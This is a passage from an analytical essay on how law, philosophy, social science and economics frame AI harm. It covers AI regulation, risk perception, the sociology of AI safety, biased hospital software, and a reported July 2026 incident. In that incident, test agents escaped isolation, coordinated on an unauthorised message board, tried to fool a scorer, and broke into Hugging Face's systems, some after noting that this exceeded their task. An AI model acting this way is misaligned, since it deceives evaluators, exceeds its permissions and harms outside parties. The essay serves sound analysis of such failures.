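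They argue that the Act mostly considers severity first and probability second, rather than multiplying the two. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric systems in public places, however small the chance that a given use harms anyone. Its rules also depend on the purpose of a system, so employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. This reading explains the bans better than expected harm does. It also means that the Act treats some rights as near-absolute limits and weighs others against business interests and the cost of regulation, which combines both positions in the philosophers' dispute about adding up benefits.

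In July 2026, the European Union extended the bans through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Omnibus. It prohibits AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for this purpose, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it by using AI for this purpose. The rule applies even if no victim proves a loss.

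### Systemic risk and the order of the deadlines

A law that classifies AI by its use is hard to apply to a model that thousands of companies can use for different things. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) note in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI technology itself as well as its particular applications. The AI Act does this with a separate category for systemic risk from general-purpose models.

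Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread through the many products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

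Recital 110, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk that include chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation. The main concerns of AI safety and AI ethics appear together because the category depends on how capable a model is and how far its effects spread, not on when the harm occurs. The recital does not rank these concerns, so it gives little guidance to a developer who can work on only one of them.

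The Act's deadlines differ by category. Article 113, as adopted and reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, applied the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, on fines for their developers, only from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that the Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. The Omnibus did delay the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, those for AI in employment, education, credit and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028.

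For 16 months, the Commission can fine a developer that neglects the systemic risks of its model, while the maker of a hiring tool has no duty under the high-risk rules to look for bias. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, so the gap does not show that lawmakers thought catastrophe more important. European discrimination and data-protection law still binds employers during this period.

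### Catastrophe in California, discrimination in Colorado

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

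The definition is easy to apply and requires no agreement about the value of future lives, but the words "single incident" exclude slow and scattered harms, however large. If biased health software led to 500 early deaths over ten years in a hundred hospitals, no single incident would reach the threshold, whereas an explosion that seriously injured 51 people would. Above the threshold, the definition treats 51 serious injuries and human extinction alike.

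Colorado instead passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 and, according to CFO Dive, argued that the term was unconstitutionally vague. The objection has some merit, because the dispute over COMPAS showed that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. However, courts have long applied terms as open as "reasonable care". A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

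The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and omits the earlier requirement for bias audits (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026). Instead, it gives people procedural rights from January 2027. A company must tell people when it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about their job, home, credit, insurance or health care. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days what role the technology played. They can ask the company to correct false data about them and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. They cannot demand that the score itself be corrected. The law creates no new private right to sue, so only the attorney general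 can enforce these rights.

One of the 300 rejected women would therefore learn that software had helped to reject her, and she could ask for a review. She would not learn from the notice that the software rejected women 50% more often than men. Colorado has given up the main advantage of risk regulation, its ability to find patterns no individual can see. In exchange, people get individual rights without the claim for compensation that often makes such rights worth using.

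### Whether governments regulate the same thing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the US and China use words such as "safety" and "risk" for different things. They call this "structural incommensurability". Their evidence comes from laws, executive orders and strategy documents of 2023 to 2025. A program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. The researchers then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

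NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −ln *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. The researchers also calculated which terms had the most links to other well-connected terms, and took these terms to show how each government exercises control.

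| | Words closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Best-connected terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management |
| US | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | education, employment, finance |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU certifies AI as a product, the US manages its reliability sector by sector, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.) In their view, international coordination fails because the three governments are regulating different things, not because they disagree about values.

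Some of the numbers are weak evidence. A word that occurs once in a text falls inside 15 successive windows of 15 words. In the US documents, "robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", so the strongest American association probably rests on a single mention. "Reliability" also appears in only 15 windows. The European link between "safety" and "health" is far better supported, with 715 shared windows, but "health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock phrase in the AI Act. The American texts include President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang caution that official texts may not match what regulators do, and that they studied only three jurisdictions over a short period.

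Their concept is also weaker than its name suggests. They describe the same word triggering different procedures in each place, so that a European certificate does not provide what a Chinese regulator asks for. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it is closer to incompatibility than to Kuhn's kind of incommensurability, since they say explicitly that officials can read each other's documents and agree on words. Nor do they claim that anyone finds safety impossible to compare with other values.

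Other comparisons find some overlap in the rules themselves. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites work by Giardini and Fritz, who found meaningful alignment between American and Chinese requirements on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity, although for certain systems the US relies on prohibitions where China requires a licence. Governments regulating entirely different things would be unlikely to agree on requirements this specific.

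## How social science frames AI harm

Guo and Zhang caution that official texts may not match what regulators do, and social scientists routinely study gaps of this kind. Their approach is called sociotechnical because they study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. For an AI system, these include the companies that build it, the organisations that buy it and the people who use it.

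An engineer who suspects a hiring model of bias compares its error rates for men and women. A sociologist may ask why the company bought the model, whether recruiters dare to overrule it, and what the people who labelled its training data earned. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) review 167 papers on the harms of large general-purpose models and trace these harms to global supply chains, labour, market forces and the make-up of the teams that build the models. They also note that people can see different risks in the same fault. If a company discovers that its screening software is racially biased, policymakers may worry about rights and equality, while the company worries about its reputation and might either fix the software or just try to keep the problem out of the news.

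Institutions can also change what a model is supposed to measure. *Measuring the Machine* uses the example of automated house valuations, which can influence the market they describe. If sellers set their asking prices by the valuation and buyers accept it, the model will look accurate partly because its valuation influenced the price.

The wider frame makes it harder to say what caused a harm and who should fix it. Reforming a labour market takes much longer than changing a model's threshold, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. If a harm has many social causes, a company may also find it easier to deny that its model contributed.

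### Five kinds of sociotechnical harm

Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 pieces of computing research for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) and sorted the harms they found into five types:

- **Representational harms** demean, stereotype or erase a social group. An image generator might draw nearly every doctor as a white man.
- **Allocative harms** deprive people of opportunities or resources, as when a hiring model rejects qualified women.
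- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. A speech recogniser may keep misunderstanding speakers of African American English, who then have to repeat themselves or change how they talk.
- **Interpersonal harms** damage people's relationships, privacy or control over their lives. A man might use a tracking app to stalk his former partner.
- **Social system harms** affect institutions, culture or the environment. Fake news reports might become so common that voters stop believing real ones.

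One system can cause several of these harms at once. The health software that overlooked Black patients both withheld care from them and worked less well for them than for white patients.

Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy sorts harms by what is damaged rather than when, so the gradual erosion of democracy fits easily into the last type. Extinction has no type of its own. They built the taxonomy from published research on algorithmic systems, a method that will mostly find harms somebody has already observed. Domínguez Hernández, Ramokapane and colleagues (2023) write in *Co-creating a Transdisciplinary Map of Technology-mediated Harms, Risks and Vulnerabilities* that technical taxonomies of online harm often sort by cause, such as a software weakness or an attacker's method, while social scientists put the effects on people first. They argue that every classification reflects its makers' goals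 and draws attention to some things over others.

### What researchers count as evidence

*Whose Safety?* compared the methods and evidence in 2,182 AI safety papers and 4,226 AI ethics papers from ten conferences. A paper could use more than one method or type of evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
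| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers rarely use the evidence that social scientists value most, which comes from participants and from systems in use. Most ethics researchers don't use it either, and only a tenth of their papers draw on participants. Ethics papers that name Black communities use such evidence more often; 21% draw on participants and 19% on systems in use. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the figures miss evidence that appears only in the body of a paper.

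The abstracts differ more sharply in how often they mention harm to people or social groups. About 78% of ethics abstracts do, compared with 11% of safety abstracts.

A tally of published methods cannot show whether safety researchers would reject an interview study or an audit. Those who study models that do not exist yet have no affected people to interview. The two groups would fail the evidence test only if safety researchers refused to count such studies even when they were available.

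### Dread and unfamiliarity

Social scientists also study why people worry about some risks more than others. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. Two groups of qualities explained much of the variation in the ratings. Slovic called the first dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, unfairly distributed and capable of killing many people at once. The second covers unknown hazards, which are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

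In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th, and their rankings closely followed annual deaths.

Loss of control over AI should score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Biased hiring is familiar and seldom kills anyone, so Slovic's work suggests that it will frighten people less even where it does more harm. (Whether fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms is a separate matter, which researchers have tested in experiments.)

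Slovic did not think lay people were simply irrational about risk. They often lacked information, but they also cared about consent, fairness and the possibility of catastrophe, which annual deaths leave out. If a technology killed nobody for 40 years and then killed a million people, its annual death count would be zero until the last year. A critic of AI safety who concludes that the public is overreacting to a frightening story could overlook these concerns.

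Slovic also argued that some accidents matter mainly as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused few if any deaths, but it led to stricter rules and public opposition that cost the industry a great deal. People took it as a sign that operators did not understand their own plant. They could reasonably take the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents the same way, even though the companies recovered.

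### How groups choose their dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people face far more dangers than they can attend to, and that each group focuses on those that fit its social order. Their examples include the Lele of what was then Zaire, who suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. The Lele connected these misfortunes with wrongdoing, often by powerful people in the village, so talking about the danger was also a way to hold someone to account.

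Douglas and Wildavsky thought that hierarchical institutions fear threats to order, people committed to markets fear threats to trade, and egalitarian groups fear the hidden damage that large organisations do. This idea extends easily to AI. A network of engineers and philanthropists who admire intelligence and large-scale impact may focus on a technical problem with billions of lives at stake, while activists who distrust big companies may focus on what those companies do to people with little power.

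This account is plausible, but almost any pattern of concern could be made to fit it afterwards. In later surveys, people's cultural outlooks usually explained only a small part of the differences in perceived risk. The theory also gives no reason to think either group is wrong. Bronchitis and lightning do kill people, as Douglas and Wildavsky accepted, and a group can have social reasons for noticing a real danger.

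### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave one of the best reasons in social science to worry about catastrophe. He asked why disasters happen in plants full of safety equipment. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

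Each of these faults was small. Perrow blamed two features of the plant for turning them into a disaster:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see.
- **Tight coupling** means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. A university, by contrast, is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Extra safety devices can prevent some failures, but they also add parts that can interact. Systems with both features are also hard to manage,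 because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

Fleets of AI agents could have both features. Suppose several companies' agents buy, sell and change software on the same network. 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that might interact, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A company can test its own agents thoroughly and still miss a harmful combination. If the agents act within seconds, people may not have time to understand one failure before the next.

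However, how tightly a model is coupled to its effects depends on how it is used. The coupling is loose if a clerk checks the model's advice the next morning, but not if the model runs a power grid. Perrow's theory also does not support every argument in AI safety. It does not require superintelligence or address whether a machine would seek power, and an accident of this kind could be terrible without threatening human survival. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) treats even extinction as AI safety's own "sociotechnical risk scenario", in which an arbitrarily capable system has escaped its designers' control.

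Other social scientists found Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents despite their complexity and speed. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's account better. Defenders of the more hopeful view can still point out that no accidental nuclear war has happened.

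Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their potential for catastrophe outweighed their benefits. Someone who applied that reasoning to AI could demand more than many safety researchers do, since they often assume that companies will build advanced systems and try to make those systems safer.

### The sociology of AI safety

Sociologists can study the people who warn about a risk as well as the risk itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

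Their introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. The same community has shaped her idea of the problem, her career and her reading.

Prize contests show how funding and standards of evidence can be connected. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. It also promised awards for work that a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, found informative (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, which made the prizes very unlikely to be paid.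 Open Philanthropy, another large funder, held a similar contest in 2023, which offered first prizes of $50,000 and received 135 submissions (Schukraft 2023). A funder that pays people to challenge its assumptions is more open than most, but it still chooses the question and the judges.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Researchers who depend on a few like-minded donors may hesitate to question those donors' priorities. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum depends partly on earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

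The community has practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. But outsiders find the work harder to trust, and the researchers may miss mistakes that a stranger would notice. One group of critics compared studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, to research on ape language 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. The critics wanted better evidence because they took scheming seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues by proposing that researchers publish their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders can check the work.

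The community is also less uniform than a description of its shared culture may suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts about how a catastrophe might happen and which mistakes the field had made, and their answers suggest division. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, which is more modest and easier to defend than claiming that a close community must be wrong.

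### TESCREAL and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above human level, grew out of seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or spreads intelligence through the universe. Rationalism here refers to the online community around LessWrong. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, these ideologies have roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that movement's racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI.

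Some of the evidence concerns the movements' origins. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Other evidence concerns people who belonged to several of the movements. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped found longtermism. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, although he expected genetic engineering to make this unimportant.

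These facts give people good reason to ask whose interests the community has in mind when it speaks of humanity's future, but they do not show that advanced AI is safe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, which auditors now use to find racial bias in software. Galton's beliefs do not make the auditors' results false. Likewise, an experiment in which a model conceals its behaviour needs to be checked on its own merits.

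Many safety researchers reject some or all of the seven ideologies, and a person can worry about losing control of AI for Perrow's reasons without holding any of them. David Krueger, a professor who works on AI risk, wrote on LessWrong that unsubstantiated claims on the forum lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident. Globaia, in a summary of the argument, notes that it concerns the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and that many people working on AI do not know of their own connection to these ideologies. The label also groups together people who want very different policies now. Torres has called the futures imagined by effective altruists and by those who want to speed up AI "more or less identical", which may be true of some of their distant hopes.

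An idea's origin matters more when the evidence is weak. If a community recruits people through arguments for AI catastrophe, its members will tend to give high estimates of the danger, whatever the true risk is. A survey of them is poor evidence of the risk, though their arguments may still be good. Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the attempt to build AGI, so a safety researcher who wants to stop it could accept much of their criticism.

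Comparable sociological studies of AI ethics are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, and although Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data cover both fields, such data cannot explain how researchers in either field decide what to believe. *Whose Safety?* cites criticism that AI ethics relies too heavily on Western philosophy, but that criticism concerns the field's ideas rather than its daily work. The sociologist David Bloor argued in the 1970s that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. On that principle, researchers should also ask who funds AI ethics, how its members make their careers, and which results they would find awkward to publish. Without such studies, readers will know much more about the social pressures on one field and may wrongly assume that the other has none.

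### The economists' version

Many economists frame AI harm in a way engineers would recognise. They estimate costs and benefits in common units and ask how incentives affect them. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Automation can also create new tasks and raise demand for other workers, so economists would try to measure AI's effect on jobs rather than infer it from the technology.

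Economists describe many other harms as externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on people outside the deal. Suppose an AI data centre runs on gas turbines whose exhaust causes its neighbours $3 million of illness a year, and switching to cleaner power would cost the company $2 million. The company saves $2 million by polluting, but society as a whole loses $1 million. Charging the company $3 million for the harm would give it a reason to switch. Weil's proposal for punitive damages applies the same reasoning to catastrophe, so the economic framing covers both near-term and long-term risks.

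A critical social scientist would ask why the company could build there without its neighbours' agreement, and why the people who live near such sites are usually poor. She might also question the $3 million figure. Economists often value an illness by what people would pay to avoid it. Poor people can pay less, so the same illness may count for less in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one. Some economists correct for this by giving extra weight to poorer people's losses, though someone still has to choose the weights.

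## Two cases described by four disciplines

Two well-documented cases offer a rough test of whether the disciplines can translate each other's claims, accept the same evidence and rank harms on a shared scale. The first is the software that overlooked sick Black patients in American hospitals in the 2010s. Researchers still use it as a standard example of bias. The second is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many people in AI safety regard the break-in as a warning.

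### Software that predicted bills

Hospitals used the software to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their diagnoses, test results and bills. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

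At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated software without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used illnesses that the software could only have predicted. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. A realistic repair would therefore have nearly doubled their share, but left it well short of the simulation's 46.5%. The study measured who would be offered help, but not whether the patients who missed out became sicker.

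A computer scientist would start with what the software predicted, which was the cost of each patient's care. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The software was fair by a standard close to the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated their illness. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The larger dataset makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to one hospital. The remedy was to change the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess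 to 7,758.

A safety researcher would call this a misspecified objective. The designers wanted to find people who needed care but trained the model to predict medical costs, which is like rewarding a cleaning robot for using bleach rather than for cleaning. This diagnosis assumes that the designers had a good goal. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that predicting cost is reasonable for that purpose. If a hospital had cared only about savings, the model would have been aligned with its wishes, and the patients would have been no better off.

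Philosophers can explain what would still be wrong. A consequentialist would object that the places went to people who needed them less. A relational theorist would object that the hospital treated past neglect of Black patients as a sign of good health, even if the extra care did little for anyone.

A lawyer would ask whether the patients had a claim. Federal law forbids racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, but since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, private claimants under the main statute have had to show that the discrimination was intentional, which is hard when the software did not use race. Officials can act without a claimant. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity (*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes the request), but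 a review limited to such algorithms would miss this one.

A social scientist would ask why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. A social scientist would also study how people used the scores. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Human review barely corrected the bias, which is discouraging for laws that rely on such review.

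### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but ran without many of the safeguards that protect customers. They got around the restrictions, exchanged messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

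The agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and gained access to an application on another company's platform. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently related to the tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

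OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents did and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

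OpenAI's analysis fits this conclusion. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it, and the attack did not raise their scores.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and did not examine the company's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment. To analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

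| Discipline | Harm | Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Agents exceed their task and permissions | Training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, weak isolation | Transcripts, failure rates with and without safeguards | Better training, monitoring and isolation |
| Philosophy | A company exposes others to a danger they never accepted | A choice to run risky tests | What staff knew and could have prevented | Limits on the risks a company may impose |
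| Law | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Possible lack of reasonable care | Earlier warnings, repair costs | Compensation, court orders, safety duties |
| Social science | A private experiment harms outsiders | Misread warnings, unclear authority | Interviews, internal messages | Clear power to stop tests, outside inquiries |

The legal case would probably be for negligence, because the main US computer-crime statute requires intentional access and OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended. But OpenAI also says in its technical report that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that it need not stop. A lawyer for Hugging Face could argue from this that the harm was foreseeable. Unlike the rejected patients' lawyers,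 she would also have an identifiable victim and an admission of whose agents did it. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on small accidents of this kind.

In sociological terms, the agents' behaviour fits half of Perrow's theory, because systems that designers meant to keep apart interacted in ways nobody planned. The other half, tight coupling, fits badly because OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observation and the break-in. It did not act in time because the leaders who handled the later alerts did not understand what the message board meant. This matches a pattern the sociologist Barry Turner described in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), in which warning signs accumulate during an "incubation period" without anyone putting them together.

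### Loss of control or poor security

Several security specialists blamed the people who set up the test. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the researcher Martin Boone says the incident looks like human error, since an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. According to an analysis from ZDNET, reposted by SoylentNews, a single reasonable precaution would have prevented the incident. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory and holds the builders morally responsible.

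OpenAI said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that the two accounts are compatible, because a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them.

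OpenAI's later experiments support the security account. With the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold. The company did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but by then it had studied the incident and knew what to look for. OpenAI produced these results about its own products, so someone else needs to check them.

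Other facts are harder to attribute to carelessness alone, because poor security explains how the agents could get out but not why so many of them tried. OpenAI found and closed a route the agents had used on 5 and 6 July, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task and then carried on, while others refused to take part.

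The dispute affects how much the incident should change estimates of long-term risk. Suppose someone puts the chance that future AI systems will be very hard to control at 10%. If a break-in like this is twice as likely when that is true as when it is false, she should raise her estimate to about 18%. If a careless laboratory would have suffered the same break-in either way, her estimate should stay at 10%.

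### What the disciplines can translate

In the hospital case, "misspecified objective" and "discrimination" describe the same fault but have different meanings. If the software had underestimated everyone's illness equally, its objective would still have been wrong, but nobody would have suffered discrimination. If it had predicted illness perfectly but the hospital had held every appointment on weekday mornings, a lawyer might see an unjustified disadvantage for people who could not leave work, while a safety researcher would find no fault in the objective. The lawyer and the researcher can each learn the other's term without giving up their own, so the mismatch is not incommensurability in Kuhn's sense.

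The technical description does not explain why the error fell on Black patients, and correcting the label would not change the unequal care that led to it. An engineer can understand the role of unequal care but may regard it as someone else's problem.

Words about intention cause more confusion in the Hugging Face case. Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment an incoherent concept because people apply it both when a model follows a harmful instruction and when it disobeys a harmless one. Specifying whose goals the model should follow removes much of this confusion. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve their tasks inside the test environment, but they did not.

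The term "motive" is more likely to create a real conflict. The investigators could write that agents were motivated to fool a scorer, but a court cannot treat software as a defendant with a guilty mind, so it has to look for a responsible person or company. A lawyer can restate the motive as the goal that best predicts what the agents did next. This describes the same behaviour without assigning blame, which matters a great deal in law but very little for predicting the next incident. The conflict is limited to this term and would not stop a court from using the investigators' findings.

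### Shared evidence and the difficulty of ranking

People in all four disciplines could use the decision of 27 June as an accepted fact. An engineer would see a monitoring system that worked and a response that failed, a lawyer notice of the danger, and a philosopher grounds for blame, while a sociologist would ask who had the authority to stop the test. Likewise, nobody needs a special theory to accept that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

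The agents' written reasoning is more contentious, since a sceptic may deny that it reveals why they acted. But she can still consider what they did. Agents that kept attacking after they had correct answers were probably not attacking to get them. *Breakthrough Journal* also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. A similar break-in by such a model would presumably count as evidence by the journal's standard, which suggests that safety researchers share that standard but disagree with the journal about whether the evidence meets it.

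The cost-predicting software probably hurt far more people than the break-in did, since, by industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools like it to about 200 million Americans a year. The break-in provides more evidence about what advanced agents may do. Neither comparison shows whether the harms can be measured on a common scale. Testing that requires two closely matched options and a small improvement to one of them, and these cases differ too much in size and kind.

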